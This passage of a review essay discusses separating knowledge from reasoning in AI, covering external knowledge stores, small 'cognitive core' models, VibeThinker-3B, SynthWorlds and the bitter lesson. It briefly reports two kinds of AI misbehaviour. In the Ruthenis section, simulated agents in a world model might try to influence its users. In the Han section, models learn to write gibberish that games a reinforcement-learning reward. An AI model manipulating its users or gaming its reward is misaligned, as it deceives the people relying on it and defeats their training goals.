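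Chaudhri and colleagues, some of whom have worked on Cyc and Wikidata, conclude that people will still be needed to maintain the store. They want to automate every step possible, with experts setting the aims and checking the results. They also report that fewer students and researchers are entering the field of knowledge representation, and that universities have no plans to replace retiring teachers.

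### A readable world model without an agent

In *Research Agenda* (2025), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes to create the store through a process that turns raw data into a world model written in symbols that people can read. A world model is a representation of how the world works that can predict what would happen in different situations. Unlike Cyc, the model would not be written by hand. It would have no goals and take no actions. Ruthenis doubts that researchers will learn to control superhuman AI agents in time, and hopes that people could instead use the model to find, for example, a method for reading neural networks or for making people more intelligent.

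In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis divides a world model into a repository of concepts and an engine for simulating situations. A database of triples provides only part of the repository. Current networks may not hold one consistent world model. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it said the tower was in Rome when asked about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

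The agenda rests on an argument about compression:

1. People understand complicated things in layers, such as cells, tissues and organs. Each layer is fairly simple to someone who knows the ones below it. Ruthenis infers that the world itself has this structure.
2. A description in layers is also the shortest, because it states shared information once. A powerful enough compression program would therefore discover the layers.
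3. If the program measures length in a language that people can read, such as Python, it has to define any new concept in that language. The cheapest definitions should be chains of simple steps that a person can follow. A neural network would be an expensive definition, because every weight would add to the length.

The compression program itself could use neural networks or any other method, since Ruthenis proposes only that its output be symbolic. Ruthenis thinks earlier attempts at symbolic learning failed because they searched through symbolic structures step by step.

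Filling the store involves three problems. The first is learning an abstraction from many examples of its parts, such as a cell from its molecules. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is recognising a known abstraction in new data, as when the same newspaper page describes different events each day. This problem has no formal theory yet. The third is sorting raw data into sets of comparable examples. Work on this has hardly begun, and it is difficult because a system needs sorted data to learn abstractions but must already know some abstractions to sort the data.

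In the comments, one reader argued that a good world model needs an agent, because there is no end to what one could learn. A researcher could discover theorems in the wrinkles of a shirt, and only an agent with goals has a reason to study one subject over another. Ruthenis replied that people can supply the goals by choosing the data. A model also doesn't have to store every idea, since it can store "triangular" and "lightbulb" separately and combine them when someone needs a triangular lightbulb.

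Another reader objected that the plan seems to require a revolution in program induction, the field that tries to infer programs from data. Researchers there have long used neural networks and layered concepts, and the reader couldn't see what advantage Ruthenis had over them, or over Cyc. Ruthenis answered that a new approach can make a hard problem easy, comparing it to building cars instead of breeding faster horses, and offered to give specific reasons in private. The objection therefore remains largely unanswered in public.

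A more unusual concern was that an accurate model of the world would contain models of people and other agents, some of which might realize they were in a simulation and try to influence its users. Ruthenis took this seriously and suggested training on physics or biology without agents, or predicting what agents do without simulating them in detail. The reader replied that agents affect nearly everything people observe, so leaving them out could make the model unreliable. Another commenter warned that someone could connect a powerful world model to a system with goals. Ruthenis proposed sharing the dangerous parts only with trusted people. The commenter objected that the founders of AI companies had probably said similar things.

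The objection most relevant to the problem of readable stores is based on Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that powerful predictors have to be complex. Ruthenis accepts this but says that a complex whole can have simple parts. For example, anyone can find and read a Wikipedia article, even though nobody can keep all of Wikipedia in mind.

That answers the theorem, which concerns only total length, but it doesn't show that compression would produce readable parts. Wikipedia is readable because its editors write for readers, which involves repeating themselves. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code usually produce code that is very hard to follow. Ruthenis expects to meet this problem and hopes to fix it with practical adjustments. No program can find the shortest description of every set of data, so a real system would have to use one that is short but not necessarily the shortest. The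 argument gives little reason to expect that people could understand that description.

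## Can a system with little built-in knowledge be generally capable?

No knowledge store holds everything a general system might need, so the language model has to fill the gaps by reasoning. Supporters of Karpathy's cognitive core, an idea that caught on in 2025, think a small network that stores few facts could do this. Critics doubt that a network can lose most of its stored facts and still reason well.

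### The case for a cognitive core

In a July 2024 post, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, Karpathy likened next-token training to a closed-book exam in reciting passages from the internet. He argued that this text mixes examples of thinking with facts, so a model has to learn both. He concluded that models would have to grow before they could shrink, because it takes a large model to rewrite the text in a cleaner form for a smaller one.

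In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that a random document from a leading developer's training data is usually junk, such as a string of stock symbols. He argued that models have to be huge to compress so much of it, and that they mostly do "memory work instead of cognitive work". With better training text, he suggested, a core might need only about a billion weights. It would recognise when it didn't know a fact and look it up.

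Karpathy also thinks that memorised text does harm. A language model can recite a long string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which people can't do after reading it once. Because people memorise badly, they have to look for general patterns, whereas a model can rely on what it has seen. Karpathy encountered this problem while writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot. It used a custom routine to coordinate eight graphics chips, but coding models kept trying to replace the routine with the standard component that most such programs use.

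Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has a similar ideal but is more interested in personalisation. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he describes "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". Context is the text that a model can read at once, and here it would include every email, book and conversation in a user's life. The model's weights would never change. A trillion tokens is over 300 times as much text as Zhao and colleagues used to train LMLM. A month later, BigDATAwire (2025) quoted Altman as adding superhuman reasoning and every imaginable tool to this description, but also as saying that OpenAI wasn't about to release such a model. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*, he said it wouldn't matter whether the model itself had the knowledge to solve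 a problem.

Other proponents stress that facts stored in a model's weights add computation to a long chain of reasoning. A billion weights full of irrelevant facts add about 20 trillion operations over a chain of 10,000 tokens. Some proponents also expect a safety benefit, because a model that has to look up facts leaves a record of its lookups, which gives people another way to check what it is reasoning about.

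### Learning to reason without human text

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that next-token training itself gets in the way of reasoning. Much of the text on the internet gives results without the steps that led to them. A model that trains on "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answer, while "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" shows the method. Text that shows the method is scarce, so they want models to generate their own through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards attempts that reach the right answer.

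To support the claim that current models' reasoning depends too much on familiar text, researchers asked six models to write simple programs in Brainf\*\*k and Befunge, two deliberately awkward programming languages. The prompts explained the rules and gave examples. The models averaged 12 per cent in Brainf\*\*k and 29 per cent in Befunge, although the same tasks are easy for them in Python. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning, did best in Brainf\*\*k, but it sorted five items only 1 per cent of the time.

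This shows that the models' programming skill didn't transfer well, but it is less clear that mixing knowledge with reasoning was the cause. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, so even a simple sorting program requires a long, exact sequence of them. A person who knew Python and had just read the rules would probably struggle too. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Han and colleagues tested their idea more directly with the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on a small board. Their self-taught program won every game against one that only imitated 100 top players. Other programs first imitated the players and were then trained by reinforcement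 learning, with a penalty for straying too far from what they had imitated. The self-taught program beat these in 66 per cent of games when the penalty was weak and 92 per cent when it was strong.

Training on human games may do less lasting harm than the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that both kinds of program could reach the same level with unlimited training and no penalty. But they argue that language model developers can't drop the penalty, because without it the models learn to write gibberish that earns a high reward.

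In the last experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion weights had to pick which of four vectors was orthogonal to a given one. Two vectors are orthogonal if the products of their matching numbers add up to zero, so (0, 0, 2) would be a correct answer for (−2, −1, 0).

| Extra training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 93% |
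| Answers without working, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

After training on bare answers, the model stopped writing out its working, so reinforcement learning had no good working to reward. This is a reason to be wary of training on answers alone. But every version started from the same Qwen model, which had already learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. The most successful version had therefore learned many facts by next-token prediction, and those facts didn't stop it from learning to reason.

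Training a language model entirely by reinforcement learning would be much harder, because the model would have to find rewarding text by chance. A vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10²³ sequences of five tokens, compared with 100,000 for a vocabulary of ten symbols. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with artificial games that use few symbols and then transferring the reasoning skill to language, though they have not yet shown that the skill would transfer.

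They would also give the model an external memory and train it to choose what to read and write. Unlike Altman, they want the context to be small. They argue that a long context gives a model more accidental patterns to exploit, and that a short one forces it to fetch only what it needs. Neither side has built its ideal system, so people who want a small reasoning network don't yet agree on how it should receive its facts.

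### Why reasoning might need knowledge

Han and colleagues give an example that makes the separation of knowledge from reasoning look doubtful: "The coffee was unbearably hot, so he poured it into a …" Most people would choose a porcelain cup over a metal one. They may be remembering what people usually do, or working out that metal would burn the man's hand. Someone who often solves the same problem also has good reason to remember the result rather than work it out again. Han and colleagues reply that a system can combine knowledge and reasoning for efficiency, provided it can also reason without relying on familiar associations.

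The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts that the most useful models will ever be nearly free of general knowledge. People learn a method from particular cases and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. A model may depend on its examples in the same way, so removing its knowledge of them could also remove the method.

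The curvature study offers some evidence on both sides. Removing narrowly used weights left logical reasoning intact but damaged arithmetic, which may rely on memorised sums. How much knowledge a model can lose and still perform a skill probably depends on the skill.

Goedecke also suggests that good reasoning may need many weights even if it needs few facts. Research at Anthropic found that a small model asked about dogs activates only a pattern for "dog", while a large model also activates patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" or "pet". If broad concepts improve reasoning and a small model has no room for them, a small core would lose some reasoning ability as well as facts.

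A further commercial objection is that even an excellent core might attract little use if a larger model were better. People once thought that having GPT-3.5 on a phone would transform computing. Small models have since overtaken GPT-3.5, but most people still prefer the much better large models available over the internet. This doesn't count against the core's design, and it matters less where privacy, cost or a poor connection rules out the large model.

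Knowledge also helps people decide what to look up. Suppose a patient tells a doctor only that they feel tired. Tiredness has so many causes that searching for it hardly narrows them down. A doctor who knows about Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones, might ask about salt cravings or darker skin, which the patient had no reason to mention. If the patient has noticed either, the doctor can look up the right blood test. A system that had never learned that these signs are linked to the disease would have no obvious reason to ask about them.

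A core could search for a list of causes and ask about each in turn, but that would be slow, and the list might leave out the important one. Karpathy concedes that a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, so it needs basic knowledge but not obscure details. The disagreement is therefore about how much knowledge counts as basic. Knowing about Addison's disease probably counts for a medical assistant but not for a travel assistant.

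### Reasoning about invented worlds

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model benefits from knowing about particular people and places. It used a language model to turn 161,000 facts from Wikidata into two matching sets of over 6,000 documents. One set used the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Apart from the names, the two sets had the same facts, sentence structure and links, so a question about one set required the same reasoning as its counterpart about the other.

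The researchers define a knowledge advantage as

knowledge advantage = score in the real world − score in the invented world

They tested six models on 1,200 questions that required between two and four facts, such as who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. Without documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 in the real world and almost nothing in the invented one, so the advantage was about 20 points. The researchers then gave them access to the documents in different ways:

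| How the model got its facts | Effect on the real world's advantage |
|---|---|
| One search before answering | Grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Searches alternating with reasoning | Shrank by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Ten documents, including all the necessary ones | Disappeared or slightly reversed |

The last row is encouraging for a cognitive core because, when the models had the right documents, they reasoned about Caleb Ardent at least as well as about Geoffrey Hinton. Gu and colleagues suggest that the invented names may even help, because the models have no stored knowledge about them that could interfere.

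The other rows support the doctor's side of the argument. Searches found the right documents less often in the invented world, so the models had more difficulty finding the facts than using them. The search program indexed the documents with a language model, which may have worked less well with names that weren't in its training data. Alternating between searching and reasoning helped because the model could use each result to choose its next query.

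A second task removed the search program. The model started on one page and had to reach another by following links. When it could see only the links, it did better in the real world by about 20 or 30 percentage points, depending on the model. Letting it read the pages reduced this gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one case, a model trying to reach the page for the Brussels metropolitan area chose the link to Ghent because it remembered that Ghent is in Belgium, which it had not learned from any page. When the models could see only the links, GPT-5-mini referred to information from outside the pages in 48 per cent of its steps, and Gemini in 60 per cent.

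These results don't show how a real core would perform. The invented world removes only specific facts about named things. The models still contain general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors and universities are in cities, which is close to the common knowledge that Zhao and colleagues chose to leave in the weights. The models had also learned to search in a world where most of the names were familiar. A model trained without such knowledge might search better, as Cohen and colleagues' placeholder model did.

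### How far can 3 billion weights go?

Small models have improved quickly. Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored about 44 per cent on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. A Gemma model with about 3 billion weights now scores about 65 per cent. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li found no comparable fall in the number of weights needed to store obscure facts, so a core with little built-in knowledge should gain more from this progress than a model that has to store those facts.

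The boldest claims for a small reasoning model come from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, began with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing model for programming, and trained it in four stages:

1. Stronger models wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems in mathematics, programming and science. Programs and other language models filtered out the faulty ones. The small model trained on the rest, and then on an especially hard selection.
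2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, first in mathematics, then in programming and then in science.
3. The model trained on the best solutions it had produced during the second stage.
4. More reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions.

During reinforcement learning, a problem that the model always solves teaches it nothing new, and one that it never solves gives it no success to learn from. The researchers therefore weighted each problem by

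w = exp( −γ · D(p, ½) )

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, D measures how far p is from one half, and γ sets how strongly that matters. A problem that the model solves half the time has D = 0 and gets the full weight of 1.

The table compares the result with another small model and three much larger ones. AIME is a mathematics contest for American school students, LiveCodeBench and OJBench contain programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

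| Model | Weights | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B matched models hundreds of times its size on AIME and nearly matched DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench. In programming contests held in April and May 2026, which are unlikely to have been in its training data, 123 of its 128 submissions passed, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. VibeThinker-3B did worse on GPQA-Diamond, which requires more knowledge.

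Xu and colleagues explain this pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. It holds that reasoning with checkable answers fits into relatively few weights because it consists of a few reusable operations, such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting errors. Broad knowledge, in this account, takes many weights because a model has to cover a huge number of separate facts and concepts.

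The results only partly fit the hypothesis. On OJBench, a set of programming problems, VibeThinker-3B trailed the three large models by 10 to 20 points, almost as much as on GPQA-Diamond. A lack of facts probably doesn't explain that gap. It might exist because hard reasoning needs many weights, as Goedecke suggests, or because the models were trained differently. AIME is also a poor test of whether the small model has caught up, because all the strong models score above 90.

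Size alone does not explain the result on GPQA-Diamond either. Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, beat VibeThinker-3B by 6 points on that test, although it was far behind on the other three. Xu and colleagues may have used capacity for mathematics and programming that another developer would have used for science. The older programming model they started from may also have contained less scientific knowledge.

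They did find that extra thinking helped less with science than with mathematics. In one procedure, the model made 32 attempts at a problem, picked out five important claims from each attempt and checked them. An attempt counted towards the final vote in proportion to

reliability = (share of claims that passed)⁵

so one failed claim out of five reduced its weight to about a third. The procedure raised the score on a hard mathematics contest, HMMT 2025, from 89.3 to 95.4, but raised GPQA-Diamond only from 70.2 to 72.9. This is what one would expect if some of the mistakes in science came from missing facts, which checking can't supply.

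VibeThinker-3B is good evidence that a small network can hold a lot of reasoning skill of a particular kind. It is weaker evidence that developers could do without large networks, because stronger models wrote the solutions it learned from. Quanta Magazine describes this method, knowledge distillation, as common for small models, since a large model can turn messy internet text into clean training data. Karpathy expected this sequence, in which the large model would still have to exist but users wouldn't have to run it.

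A cognitive core would also have to work outside mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answer. Xu and colleagues don't claim that their model does. They tested how well it reasons with the knowledge in its weights, but didn't test whether it can find information it lacks. Giving it a search engine for the science questions would have tested Karpathy's idea more directly.

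### A language model as the surface of a larger system

Some people who want more general AI would give the language model an even smaller role. The Integrated Substrate Model (ISM) treats it as the surface of a system whose thinking happens elsewhere. The design has five layers:

- a language model that reads and writes
- a layer for reasoning and for a model of the world
- divided memories, with filters that control what passes between them
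- a layer that adjusts the system's behaviour to fit its values
- a supervisor that monitors the rest

The ISM's layers influence each other through feedback. This makes it broader than MRKL or Logic-LM, which send individual questions to a calculator or a solver. It also differs from CoALA, in which the language model does the reasoning and makes most of the decisions.

So far, the ISM is an outline with a diagram, with no working program or test results. It is meant as a way of thinking about general AI, not as a system that achieves it. Building it would be harder than separating the layers on paper. A builder would need a reasoning layer that can handle any subject, which Cyc never achieved, and a way to translate ordinary language for that layer, which is where systems with solvers make most of their mistakes.

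### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton gave a general reason to distrust such designs. Researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into AI programs. This helps at first, but then progress slows, and simpler methods that make better use of growing computing power overtake these programs. In 1997, a chess program beat the world champion mainly by searching huge numbers of moves. Go programs later won by combining search with learning. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, which keep improving as computers become faster.

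Cyc fits this pattern closely, since language models learned from text much of the common sense that Cyc's staff had written down. The lesson also counts against smaller hand-made design decisions, such as KARLA's fixed list of 99 relations for YAGO or LMLM's rule that every fact must be a triple. Co-LMLM, which learns its own queries instead of writing them in words, was much better at finding obscure facts.

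But Sutton's argument still allows some divisions that people design. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, yet its designers kept the network that suggests moves and judges positions separate from the program that searches through possible continuations. The division worked because both parts benefited from more computation. A large external store has a similar advantage, since it can grow as storage gets cheaper and nobody has to decide in advance how the model should reason about its contents.

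The lesson is a weaker objection to divisions that are learned in training. DeepSeek's engineers designed the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but training determined their contents. Because training only reduces prediction error, it may duplicate facts in the main network or, as in Vollmer's Metis models, leave the tables unused. To keep facts where people can read and delete them, someone has to impose at least part of the division.

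Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods become most capable, so it has little bearing on the aim of making stored knowledge easy to correct. A hospital that must correct a patient's record may accept a somewhat less capable system if its staff can edit what it stores. Sutton also generalised from a few fields with clear measures of success, so his conclusion is a reasonable prediction but may not hold in every field.

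### The leading systems of 2026

The evidence so far favours Sutton's view. The most capable systems of late 2026 are large general-purpose networks, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable models, that can also search the web and run programs. The companies don't publish the models' sizes, but Li roughly estimated that an earlier one, GPT-5.5, had trillions of weights. No small core with a search engine has shown a comparable range of abilities.

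Han and colleagues expected next-token training to instill a limited kind of reasoning that the models would struggle to escape through later reinforcement learning. Leading developers still start with next-token training, and OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That result weakens the claim that a network can't reason well while it also stores facts. Reinforcement learning from scratch might have produced even better reasoners, but nobody has trained such a model for comparison.

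Karpathy's worry about distraction also looks less serious now. In October 2025, Karpathy found coding models of little use for a program as unusual as nanochat. The following June, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying of Claude Fable 5, "You can ask for anything". The examples included a full monitoring dashboard designed for a single project. If memorised habits caused the earlier problem, Anthropic seems to have reduced it in a model that still knows a great deal.

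The idea that a language model should serve only as an interface has fared worst. In the leading systems, as in Lin and Xu's experiment with Python, the language model still does the reasoning and the tools assist it.

These systems still support part of the case for separation, because much of their ability depends on what surrounds the network. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent after the company changed how the system kept earlier reasoning and managed the context. The model itself was unchanged, and it needed only a sixth as many output tokens. Better memory outside the weights can evidently help a general system a lot, although in this case it held the model's own recent work and not facts about the world.

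VibeThinker-3B and the invented worlds both suggest that a model can do a good deal of reasoning without most of the specific facts that a large model stores. The success of large models doesn't show that they need all those facts. The richest companies built large models and improved them for years, while the best-known small reasoning models came from developers with far less money, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of size from the effect of investment.

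An external store also keeps its practical advantages, because greater ability doesn't make it easier for an owner to find and delete a fact in a model's weights.
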